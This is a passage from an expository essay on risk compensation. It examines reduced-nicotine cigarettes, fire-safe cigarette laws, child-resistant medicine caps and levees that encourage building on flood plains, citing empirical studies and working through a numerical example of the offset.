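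A later experiment shows that craving alone is not enough to make smokers compensate. In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes*, Donny, Denlinger and colleagues (2015) gave 840 smokers free cigarettes for six weeks without telling them their nicotine content. Smokers given the lowest-nicotine cigarettes smoked about 15 a day, compared with 21 for those given cigarettes with an ordinary amount, and did not inhale significantly more smoke. Smokers can get more nicotine from a ventilated cigarette by puffing harder because its tobacco still contains plenty, but the lowest-nicotine tobacco in the experiment contained too little for this to work. The trial was short, however, and some participants also smoked their own cigarettes.

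### Cigarettes that go out by themselves

Another change to cigarettes was meant to reduce fires. In 2004, New York became the first American state to require cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is puffing on them, and every state had a similar law by 2011. Bands of thicker paper slow the burning, so a cigarette dropped on a sofa is less likely to set it alight. The laws imposed the change on all smokers, who might notice having to relight a cigarette but had little reason to think about the paper.

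Alpert, Christiani and colleagues (2014) studied accidental house fires in Massachusetts and found that the odds of a fire caused by a cigarette were 28% lower under the standard. The reduction was especially large for fires involving human factors such as falling asleep. A sleeping person cannot change his behaviour, though he could have become more willing to smoke in bed before he fell asleep.

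Yau and Marshall (2014) compared states and estimated that fire-safe cigarette laws cut deaths from all residential fires by 19%. That seems too large, because smoking causes roughly a quarter of American home-fire deaths, and deaths from fires started by smoking would have had to fall by about three quarters. Smoking was also becoming less common, and other fire precautions may have improved at the same time.

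The size of the offset is unknown, because nobody has a good estimate of how much the cigarette paper would reduce fires if smokers behaved as before. The official test requires that no more than a quarter of cigarettes burn to the end, but it is done on a pad of filter paper, which is quite different from a sofa. If the Massachusetts estimate is right, changes in smokers' behaviour did not cancel the whole benefit.

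### Medicine bottles and the lulling effect

Child-resistant caps were also compulsory but much easier to notice. The United States began requiring them on aspirin in 1972. In *The Lulling Effect*, the economist Kip Viscusi (1984) found no fall in aspirin poisonings among young children that he could attribute to the caps. Poisonings from other painkillers rose, and he estimated that reduced care was causing about 3,500 additional poisonings a year.

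Viscusi proposed that child-resistant caps had lulled parents into a false sense of security. Parents might leave aspirin within a child's reach because they thought the bottle was childproof, and then become careless with the whole medicine cabinet, including painkillers that were not yet required to have a special cap. He estimated that parents' behaviour offset all of the caps' benefit for aspirin and did further harm elsewhere.

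Some of this may not be risk compensation. Many poisonings involved bottles that somebody had left open, and a parent with stiff fingers may leave a cap off because it is a nuisance, not because he feels safe. A cap that is easier to use would solve that problem, but it would not make parents more careful if they trust the cap too much.

The rise in other poisonings is also ambiguous. Acetaminophen, the main rival to aspirin, was becoming more popular in the 1970s. When more homes have a medicine, more children will find it, even if parents are as careful as ever. Viscusi's interpretation requires a larger rise in poisonings than the growth in use would explain.

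Gregory Rodgers (1996), an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reached a much more favourable conclusion in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*. After allowing for the long-term trend and changes in the use of medicines, he estimated that the caps reduced the death rate among children under five by 45%, saving about 460 lives between 1974 and 1992. The accuracy of his estimate, like Peltzman's, depends on its forecast of how many deaths would have occurred without the rule.

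The two results may not conflict. Viscusi counted poisonings from painkillers, and Rodgers counted deaths from prescription drugs. A cap that slows a child down may limit him to two tablets instead of twenty before someone finds him. Poisonings would then stay level while deaths fell. Even if parents did become less careful, the caps seem to have kept a good part of their most important benefit, preventing deaths.

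### Building behind levees

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land, protects everyone behind it whether they want it or not. People who see it every day may still forget what it is for, especially if it has held for decades. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that flood defences could encourage people to settle on dangerous land, which would make losses worse when a large flood came.

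Suppose a river floods a plain once every ten years on average, and each flood destroys $10 million of property. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A levee reduces the chance of a flood to one in a hundred a year, so the expected loss falls by $900,000 to $100,000. Developers then build on the plain until it holds $60 million of property. The expected loss rises to $600,000, which offsets 56% of the levee's benefit. The average loss is still lower than before the levee, but a single flood would now destroy six times as much.

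A levee can lead to more building on a flood plain by raising land prices, even if nobody feels braver. If flooding used to cost a plot's owner an average of $2,000 a year and the levee saves $1,800 of that, a buyer who wants a 5% return would pay $36,000 more for the plot. Land that was fit only for grazing becomes worth building on. The developer responds to the price, and the family who later buys a house there may never have heard of the levee.

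Government rules can strengthen the effect. In the United States, land behind a levee that meets the federal standard for a one-in-a-hundred-year flood usually falls outside the official high-risk zone, so lenders do not have to require flood insurance and builders do not have to raise the houses. Yet a 1% chance of such a flood each year adds up to 26% over a 30-year mortgage. Ludy and Kondolf (2012) surveyed residents of such a development in Stockton, California, and found that even well-educated people did not understand that they could still be flooded.

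Planners sometimes count on people building behind new flood defences. Raymond Burby reports in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that when the Army Corps of Engineers justified new defences for New Orleans in the 1960s, it expected 79% of the benefits to come from new development. Such development can be worthwhile, because people gain from living and working on the land. It stops being worthwhile if they underestimate the remaining danger, or if taxpayers bear the losses when the levee fails. The second problem is moral hazard rather than risk compensation.

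Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) compared areas with different levels of flood protection along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Population density had grown more where protection was better. In the 2017 floods, death rates were lower where protection was weaker, perhaps because people used to flooding know when to leave and keep their belongings off the floor. A levee may therefore affect both how cautious people are and where they settle.

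But governments build levees where towns are already growing, so some of the extra people might have come anyway. Comparing death rates in one flood also leaves out the smaller floods that the levees stopped. To measure the offset, researchers would have to follow similar places through both the decades when the levees held and the flood when they failed, and count the people who moved in before the failure.
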